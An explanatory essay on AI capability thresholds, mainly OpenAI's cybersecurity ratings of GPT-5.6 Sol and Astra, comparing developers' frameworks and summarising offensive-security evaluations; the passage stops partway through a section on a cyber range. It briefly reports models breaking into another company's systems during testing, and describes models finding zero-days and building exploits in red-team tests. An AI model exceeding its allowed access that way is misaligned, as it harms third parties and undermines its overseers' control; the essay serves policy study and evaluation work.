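# Capability thresholds for AI models and the serious harm possible below them

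## What capability thresholds are for and how a model can fall below one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer describes in advance, along with the stronger safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches it. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, a family of three models whose flagship is called Sol. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, Sol can find software vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing it could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI therefore places Sol below Critical, the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds.

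A model like that may still do much of the work for someone who can do the rest. Most leading developers now rely on such thresholds, and lawmakers have built on them, so it matters beyond OpenAI how much harm such models make possible and whether developers guard against it. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, with biological weapons as the main contrasting case.

### Safety frameworks and why they come early

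Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In its 2026 announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, points out that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

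OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes who would do the harm, to what target, by what steps, and what now stops them. It uses this to set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if its abilities open a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what adequate safeguards would be at that level, it commits to halting development until it has.

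In that policy, OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Serious harm is a wider category that includes any major loss or injury to people or institutions. Most people would call an attack that closed a region's hospitals for a week serious, though it might fall far below OpenAI's cut-off. OpenAI uses a lower figure for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

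The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two reasons in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) for setting thresholds before a dangerous model exists. Safeguards against the gravest risks can take a long time and a lot of money to build, so a developer that waits until it finds the dangerous capability will start late. A company without a prior commitment will also tend to decide case by case, when it already has a finished product to release. Anthropic's original policy applied the same logic more strictly. According to GovAI, the company defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

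But deciding early means the developer has to guess which abilities will matter before anyone has seen how attackers actually use the models. OpenAI noted in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models had abilities near these levels. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it would revise the framework to fit more capable models and the settings in which they operate.

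### What a threshold can measure

A capability threshold is one of several ways to draw the line, and the others help to show what it leaves open.

The crudest kind of threshold is based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for reporting requirements at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let smaller models do what once took larger ones, and some very large models may lack dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum would use it only as a first filter.

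A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use a model to do a given amount of economic damage. Nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably, because AI lacks the long failure records and good understanding of causes that aviation has.

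Some developers set outcome thresholds. They identify results they consider intolerable and scenarios in which misuse of a model could cause them. Testers then ask whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum, which cites Meta's framework as its example, sees this as a possible way to connect capability to risk.

Capability thresholds are the most common choice. They track danger more closely than compute does, and testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what will happen once people have it. But they are still only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions, but set them by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then tracing the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and placing the threshold where the estimated risk would become too great. If this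 threat modeling misses a path to harm that requires less ability, the threshold will be too high for that path, however carefully the developer tests the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

### The parts of a cyberattack

Understanding what Sol can and cannot do requires some terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw, for instance to run commands on another person's machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch is available when an attacker uses it.

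Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Many flaws at first only crash a program. The attacker then tries to turn the crash into a controllable effect, such as reading memory that should stay hidden, altering it, or diverting the program to instructions they choose. Each of these is an exploit primitive, a building block that is not yet a working attack. OpenAI calls these "pieces of exploits" in its description of Sol.

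Even a complete exploit is usually only one stage of an attack. An end-to-end attack runs from first access to final effect, such as stolen records or a disabled service, and along the way the intruder may have to move between machines, gain further privileges and avoid detection. How hard this is depends on the target. A "hardened" target has strong, current defences, but security specialists have no agreed measure of how strong they must be, so any threshold that uses the word leaves much open to interpretation.

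Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a model than without it. Developers use different baselines for "without it". For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. Uplift is partial when a model helps with some steps of a harmful act but cannot do all of it.

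### Two meanings of "below the threshold"

A model can be below every threshold in an area, in which case its developer's framework requires no special safeguards there. It can also be between a lower threshold and a higher one, in which case it has safeguards, but not the strictest. GPT-5.6 is an example of both. None of its three models reached High in AI self-improvement, while in cybersecurity OpenAI treated all three as High but below Critical. The cybersecurity rating makes Sol a useful test case.

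OpenAI's system card for *GPT-5.2-Codex*, an earlier coding model, called it very capable in cybersecurity but short of High, which placed it below every cyber threshold. At launch, OpenAI said it had nevertheless added safeguards because of the model's increased cyber capability, and that it was already planning as though each new model might reach High. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time with the next release, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

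Under OpenAI's own scheme, a model can help with live attacks and still be rated below High. The company's governance framework sorts cyber capability into three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the wording of High and Critical. The lowest tier covers models that offer no more than public sources do, but also models that may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" by known methods. The listed examples include a coordinated campaign against several organisations.

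Sol's High rating brought stricter safeguards. OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and it reserved the most sensitive cyber capabilities for defenders it had vetted. A Critical rating brings further precautions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next major model, Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had already been monitoring training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools, and it extended this monitoring to all tool use by Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra,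 with a *Safety overview* (2026) that described it as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

Not all of the extra caution came from the rating, because OpenAI was tightening its controls that summer anyway after models broke into another company's systems during testing. Still, the move from High to Critical changed how the company developed the model as well as how it released it. Sol is no longer OpenAI's most capable model, but it remains a well-documented case of a model just below such a threshold.

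### The argument in four premises

The case that a threshold can leave too much harm beneath it needs four things to be true:

1. A model can do much of a harmful act without meeting a threshold that describes the whole act.
2. Help with part of an act can lead to serious harm.
3. Other tools would not have given the same help, and better defence does not cancel it.
4. The developer's response depends on which side of the threshold a model falls, so harm from models below it meets too little protection.

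The claim about whole acts is the easiest to accept, and GPT-5.6 by itself is almost enough evidence to establish it. But the claim does not apply to every threshold. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold as uplift with high-impact attacks, and a model could provide that uplift without completing an attack itself.

Whether partial help leads to serious harm depends on who receives it. OpenAI observes in the GPT-5.6 card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and treats this as a reason for confidence, since a safeguard that blocks any one step stops the attack. But a skilled group that can already complete every step except one needs the model's help only with that one, while a novice who can't complete most of them gains little from help with a few.

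How much danger a model adds depends on which tools it is compared with. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. It gives the tools of 2021 as an example of that baseline. But a model can add a great deal to the tools of 2021 and almost nothing to what a rival's model already offers in 2026. Whether one more release makes things worse depends on its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the tools and models now available. Defenders use the models too. OpenAI's testing suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, though the company expects that this advantage may shrink as offensive abilities improve.

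Of the argument's premises, the one about safeguards is the hardest to support with Sol as the example. For a model below High, a critic can say that the framework requires no special protection, even if the developer chooses to add some. Sol had substantial protection, so the critic has to show that safeguards designed for High let serious harm through. OpenAI can reply that it put barriers at several points along the chain, and that its safeguards also address many harms smaller than its definition of severe. The critic therefore can't make the case just by showing that High and Critical models are treated differently.

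The premises also support different conclusions. If a model below the threshold does part of an attack that causes serious harm, it has contributed to that harm, which answers the question in a weak sense. The comparison with other tools and defences is needed to show that the harm would not have happened anyway. The fault lies with where the developer set the threshold, rather than with a safeguard that failed, only if the safeguards were too weak because of the rating.

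## What a threshold definition includes and what it leaves out

Two developers can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached a dangerous level, because they define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without meeting Google DeepMind's.

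The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques the attacker uses, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. A threshold summarizes many such scenarios in a sentence or two. Whoever writes it has to choose how much harm to worry about, whose abilities the model must raise, how well defended the target is, how much the model must do alone, and what to compare it with. Each choice excludes some cases. For example, a threshold about novices leaves out help to experts, and one about well-defended targets leaves out attacks on less protected ones.

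### Five developers' cyber thresholds

The table breaks down the cyber thresholds of five developers. Most of the wording comes from Anterola and colleagues and from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a University of California, Berkeley survey by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026). The dates are those of the versions these researchers used.

| Developer and level | What a model must do to reach it | Attacker | Target | Compared with |
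|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | "Existing bottlenecks", no date |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | With tools, develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" without human intervention, or devise and execute novel end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal | Not stated | "Many hardened real-world critical systems", or "hardened targets" | Not stated |
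| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 (September 2025) | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Microsoft, High (2025) | Give meaningful uplift in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill | Any, including critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Critical (2025) | Give meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enable novel and effective strategies | Low skill for the vulnerabilities, well-resourced experts for the strategies | "Hardened targets", for the strategies | Not stated |
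| Meta (2025) | Uniquely enable a scenario leading to automated compromise of a company network, automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or widespread damage from fraud | Not stated | Networks and popular software protected by best practice; for fraud, people and companies generally | Black-market prices, and for zero-days also the time human experts need |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

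Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still has a cyber section among its misuse levels. It also adds "tracked capability levels" in certain areas, alongside the existing critical ones. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered these an improvement but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

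Anthropic's previous policy described the cyber ability that concerned it as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, but left the exact threshold and the safeguards for later. According to Anterola and colleagues, the 2026 version dropped the category without settling either question. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but that policy no longer has even a provisional threshold for them. Anthropic sorts cyber risk into tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Jackson and colleagues note that the tiers take account of novelty, persistence and automation, but that Anthropic does not explicitly link them to thresholds. At the time of their survey, xAI relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber misuse, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger but set no threshold for it.

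The biggest difference in the table is between OpenAI's threshold, which describes an ability, and Google DeepMind's, which describes an outcome. Suppose a model can automate attacks on moderately defended companies, but defenders would stop most of them. It could meet OpenAI's High threshold, while Google DeepMind could conclude that it adds too little expected harm to meet its own. A model that automates nothing, but makes skilled intruders twice as likely to succeed, could meet Google DeepMind's threshold and not OpenAI's. An outcome threshold is therefore better at catching partial uplift. But applying it requires an estimate of the harm, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale".

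Meta also starts from outcomes, including large-scale fraud and scams, which OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention. But "uniquely enable" is a demanding test. Taken literally, it excludes a model that gives a criminal valuable help that another tool could also give, and a model that supplies only part of what the scenario needs.

### Which attackers count, and against what baseline

Microsoft is unusually explicit about which attackers its thresholds cover. Its High level covers people of low to medium skill. Only its Critical level covers experts, and only if the model enables them to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. Neither level covers experts who use a model to run familiar attacks faster. Amazon's threshold has a similar gap because it concerns a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations.

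Magic, a company that builds AI for writing code, has a threshold that covers help to experts and quantifies it. Jackson and colleagues report that the threshold includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. It also includes giving a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. A model that made the expert's work five times cheaper would not meet the first criterion, even though it could help a lot. But an outsider can see where Magic drew the line and argue that it should be lower.

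OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical don't specify an attacker, so in principle help to anyone counts. Its governance framework has a tier that otherwise matches High but also requires the model to give substantial uplift to "small organizations". Read narrowly, this condition would exclude a model that mainly helps a state intelligence service with a large staff.

The baseline against which a model is compared matters most over time. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world that has no generative AI, so gains from one model to the next accumulate. Amazon compares it with publicly available research and tools, so the baseline rises as those tools improve. A series of models could each add a little to what was already available and never reach a threshold like Amazon's, even if the last was far more dangerous than the tools available before the first. OpenAI refers to "existing bottlenecks"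 without saying when they had to exist, so its definition could support either comparison.

### What OpenAI's High threshold covers

The High threshold reflects OpenAI's concern about the volume of attacks. OpenAI explains that a model that removes the limits on malicious activity could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between offence and defence. That concern covers many ordinary attacks, none of which would be catastrophic alone. It applies less well to a skilled team that lacks only one exploit for a single operation.

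*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 review from AI Lab Watch, raised a related objection. It called the High threshold vague and observed that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automated their work. OpenAI could reply that its phrase "including by automating" suggests there are other ways to remove a bottleneck, and making each hacker ten times as productive might be one of them. But outsiders can't tell from the wording whether OpenAI would count it.

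The two examples in High also have different conditions. A model that automates whole operations must be able to do so against reasonably hardened targets. For a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, OpenAI doesn't specify how well defended the target must be. It says only that the vulnerabilities must be "operationally relevant", another phrase it doesn't define. The model must automate both discovery and exploitation, so one that finds vulnerabilities but leaves people to write the exploits meets only half of the description.

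### What "hardened" means

OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", either where it sets out the thresholds or where it explains its ratings of GPT-5.6 and Astra. In September 2026, it paraphrased the Critical threshold in plainer language and used the phrase "well-protected systems", which is only a synonym. Meta comes closer to a usable description. Its example of a company network protected by best practice has every software patch installed and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password.

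OpenAI's tests give a better idea of what it means by "hardened". To rule out that Sol had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI tested it on widely deployed, hardened software, including browsers, and looked for working exploits against standard configurations. For Astra, it used a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In these tests, "hardened" describes software that its makers built to resist exploitation.

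An organisation can use hardened software and still have weak defences elsewhere. A hospital may run the most secure browser available but have an old, unpatched mail server, or a helpdesk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing. A model that cannot break the browser may still help someone get into the hospital. OpenAI's wording does not settle whether that hospital is hardened, reasonably hardened or neither, and the answer could determine which threshold an attack on it is evidence for. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, avoids this problem by explicitly covering both secured and unsecured targets, but it still requires that the damage could be critical.

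### Reading the Critical threshold closely

A model reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. Several words in these conditions narrow them considerably.

OpenAI attaches no number to "many". If the word is taken literally, a model that could break only one operating system would not meet the first condition, even if a billion devices ran that system. OpenAI seems to have applied the word less strictly when it rated Astra Critical. The expert assessments it described involved one browser and one operating system. In the browser, Astra built a full chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with complete control. Astra also found and used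 two zero-days during an automated test based on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. This evidence is a modest basis for "many", though OpenAI may have had more.

The phrase "all severity levels" probably matters more. Security specialists grade flaws by severity, with critical at the top, so a model that could exploit everything below the top grade would not meet the definition. Part of the case for keeping Sol below Critical was that it produced no functional critical-severity exploit in any of the software projects OpenAI tested. Yet OpenAI also reports that Irregular, a security company that evaluated Sol, found the model could discover high-impact zero-days in widely used products. One flaw in a widely deployed database lets users with read-only access change or delete any data. A criminal with a stolen read-only login could use a flaw like that to destroy a company's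 records.

The condition "without human intervention" excludes the way a skilled attacker would most naturally use a model, which is to work alongside it. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol researched vulnerabilities for days at a time, under supervision and with some redirection. It mainly lacked judgment about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. An experienced exploit developer has that judgment, so the two together might produce an exploit that neither could produce alone. That exploit would not meet the condition, because a person took part. OpenAI paraphrases the condition more loosely for Astra, saying that the model works without a person "guiding each step", which seems to allow some guidance.

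The second route to Critical requires "novel strategies". OpenAI's reason is that novel operations are unpredictable and generally pose the most serious threat. But a known method that still works can do just as much damage, and a model that could break into hardened targets on its own using known methods would not clearly qualify.

These conditions leave a wide gap between the two thresholds. High mainly covers attacks at scale, and Critical covers what a model can do without people. A model that makes one expert team much more likely to succeed against one important target may not clearly fit either. It may well be rated High because of its other abilities, as Sol was, but readers can then learn little about this danger from the rating.

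### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's financial cut-off for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is very high by the standards of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite a rough estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that minimum is two-fifths of the central estimate for a year. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion, less than a tenth of that minimum.

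California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much lower thresholds than OpenAI. They define catastrophic risks as those that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least 200 times higher, so a cyberattack that did $5 billion of property damage would exceed California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's. The comparison is not exact, because SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, while OpenAI refers to economic damage and mentions no such limit. A thousand separate attacks costing $300 million each would together meet OpenAI's figure for severe harm, though none of them would reach $1 billion.

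The "materially contributing" standard also suits partial help better. A model can contribute materially to an attack without being able to carry it out, so the laws cover lesser kinds of involvement as well as smaller harms.

The EU AI Act describes systemic risk by its effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, without giving a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. OpenAI's governance framework uses one definition of systemic risk for both the Code and California's SB 53. That definition includes harm above the figures in SB 53 but is not limited to it, so it can also cover smaller harms.

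However, OpenAI has not changed its capability thresholds to match the lower figures. The governance framework's upper two cyber tiers mirror High and Critical, so the same capability descriptions now serve two harm cut-offs that differ by a factor of at least 200. High may already have been low enough to cover a billion-dollar attack. Alternatively, OpenAI may never have derived the capabilities from the amount of harm, the method Koessler and colleagues recommend for setting a threshold. OpenAI presents the tiers without a calculation that would show which explanation is right.

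### Which dangers get a threshold at all

Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it and sets thresholds for it:

1. The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, so that tests can track the abilities that matter for the harm.
3. It is severe, with at least one plausible threat model that reaches the cut-off.
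4. It is net new, so it depends on frontier AI.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so the harm is either felt at once or bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI applies these criteria to whole areas of capability. Cybersecurity qualified because of its worst scenarios, but OpenAI set thresholds for the entire area, and the resulting safeguards can also stop much smaller attacks. The criteria still affect where the thresholds fall, because OpenAI writes the thresholds with severe harm in mind. Requiring risks to be measurable also favours descriptions of what a model does alone, since running a model through a set of tests is easier than studying hundreds of people working with it. The last criterion favours sudden disasters over losses that build up slowly and that someone could, in theory, put right.

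The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version left persuasion out because such risks did not fit its criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the second version, promised "a sharper focus" on the most important risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. OpenAI's governance framework has since listed harmful manipulation among the systemic risks, although the company calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

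OpenAI says it sets the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly explained that it had sharpened its definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, because the strictest controls would soon mean very little if every model that could help with a phishing email triggered them. But a good reason for having a high threshold does not show that one or two high thresholds are enough. Below them, the public has to rely on safeguards the developer chooses, and there is no stated level of danger at which the developer must add more.

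### How outside reviewers judge the definitions

The harshest assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which SaferAI researchers scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI gives a severity but no probability. It says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

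The scores reflect whether a commitment was present in writing, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. The researchers grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and some of the frameworks have changed since they were scored. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a good deal of the vagueness is avoidable.

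Other reviewers find the thresholds poorly justified. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many of them rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. Anterola and colleagues call the way companies set them ad hoc, and add that outsiders often cannot check the results because the tests are private. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model behind each threshold. Its reasoning may therefore be better than the published text suggests, but readers cannot verify this.

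The AI Lab Watch review criticises OpenAI's thresholds but offers a partial defence of imprecise ones. Its author thought the stakes of misuse were relatively low for models that people can reach only through the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, someone would notice, and the company could withdraw the model. This is a fair point about catastrophes, but it does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. It also relies on smaller harms as the warning signal, so some people would be harmed before the company acted.

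Vague wording may soon have legal consequences as well. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. It would be hard to prove that a company had misjudged a model's ability to attack "hardened" targets if the company never defined "hardened". OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 wording, but it could define the term in its revision of the Preparedness Framework, which was already under way in August according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

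## How a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold

No test can directly measure whether a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", so OpenAI has to choose proxy tasks, decide what score would be worrying, and interpret the results. Because the definitions use vague words such as "hardened" and "many", these choices largely determine what the threshold means in practice.

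### From the threshold to a verdict

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI relies on two kinds of evidence. Scalable evaluations are automated tests of abilities close to the one the capability threshold describes. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, and evaluations by outside organisations.

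The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A score alone does not determine the outcome, because OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

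Sol's biology results show the simplest form of this process. OpenAI used three tests related to protein and DNA design as indicators of the Critical level. One required the model to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI set the indicator for this test at 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of its own specialists. Sol scored 7.6%, even with four tries at each problem. It also did not reach the other two indicators, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Sol as Critical in biology.

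OpenAI reports no such number for the Critical level in cybersecurity. The finding depended on whether Sol could produce working exploits and how experts interpreted what it produced instead. The AI Lab Watch review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in each model's system card.

A finding that a model is below a threshold also depends on elicitation, the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out its full ability. A model that refuses a task can look incapable of it. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The company still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

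### OpenAI's own cyber tests

Sol did well on the tests for High. The main one consists of 63 capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles in which the solver must find and use a weakness to recover a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI chose public puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a large computing budget, and gave Sol a Linux machine with common security tools. Sol scored 96.7%, and the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, also exceeded the indicator. Sol's score is so close to the maximum that the test can't measure how far beyond the indicator Sol is.

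The other test for High, CVE-Bench, uses real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI used 34 of them and gave the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. It measured how often a single attempt succeeded, partly because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. The GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than their predecessors. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated from OpenAI's chart that the score was above 90% at high enough effort.

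OpenAI assigned only one of its own tests to the Critical threshold. In this open-ended test, called VulnLMP, Sol researched vulnerabilities for days at a time. It had the source code of real, widely used, hardened software and could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. A crash counted only as a lead. For stronger credit, Sol needed reproducible evidence that a flaw affected security or yielded a controlled exploit primitive, and Sol did not control the checks.

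Sol found credible flaws in how hardened programs handle memory and developed some of them into primitives. In one case, it gained some control over a program that GPT-5.5 had only been able to crash. But Sol never produced a full working chain of exploits on its own. OpenAI says the main bottleneck was the weak judgment described earlier, not the breadth of the model's search. Sol also struggled to discard bugs that could never do more than crash a program.

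OpenAI used this result as evidence both that Sol is High and that it is not Critical. It then concluded that Terra and Luna are not Critical either, without making a separate case for each, because they are smaller and scored lower on tests such as the capture-the-flag tasks.

Mowshowitz thought that Sol had come reasonably close to completing a full attack chain. He argued that Sol and GPT-5.5 could each do any individual step that Anthropic's Mythos could, but that Mythos differed from them in being able to complete the whole chain. He considered OpenAI's bar for Critical a little too high, but agreed that the test should be whether a model can complete the attack. If he is right about the individual steps, Sol's rating depends almost entirely on its failure to combine them.

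### Tests by outside organisations

Two outside organisations tested Sol before its general release: Irregular, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. OpenAI published most of their results in the system card, and the results can be used to compare Sol with GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): real, current systems | 19 of 197 challenges solved | 11 of 205 challenges solved |
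| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): multi-stage operations | 28% average success | About 25% average success |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular): simulated network attacks | 98% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 92% |
| Atomic Challenges: avoiding detection | 56% | 54% |
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks (AISI) | 95.0% ± 9.8% | 85.0% ± 11.6% |
| The Last Ones (AISI): 32-step network attack | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
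| Doing Life (AISI): 23-step attack on a better-defended network | Not completed; reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts | Reached step 21 in 1 of 10 attempts |

FrontierCyber is unusual because it has no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model gets a fixed goal and a current, off-the-shelf product with its normal defences, but no indication of where to look. Sol solved 5 of the 44 challenges that Irregular classed as easy, 10 of the 77 medium, 4 of the 67 hard, and none of the 9 elite, the top level.

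The success rate was only about 10%, but each success meant compromising a current, commonly used system. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw described earlier. In another case, Sol noticed that developers had just fixed a bug in their source code but had not yet released the fix. It had a working exploit about five hours after they made the change, and users got the fix four days later. Irregular doesn't consider the most severe flaws a sign that Sol had reached a new level, because GPT-5.5 had found them too.

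Irregular found that Sol was still limited against hardened targets and weak at coordinating an operation, turning findings into something usable, and keeping the operation hidden. Sol averaged 91% on individual vulnerability tasks but only 28% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole operations, although it completed 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well at separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes.

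### The Last Ones and the networks Sol could attack

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network on which evaluators measure how far a model gets through a multi-step attack. It has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

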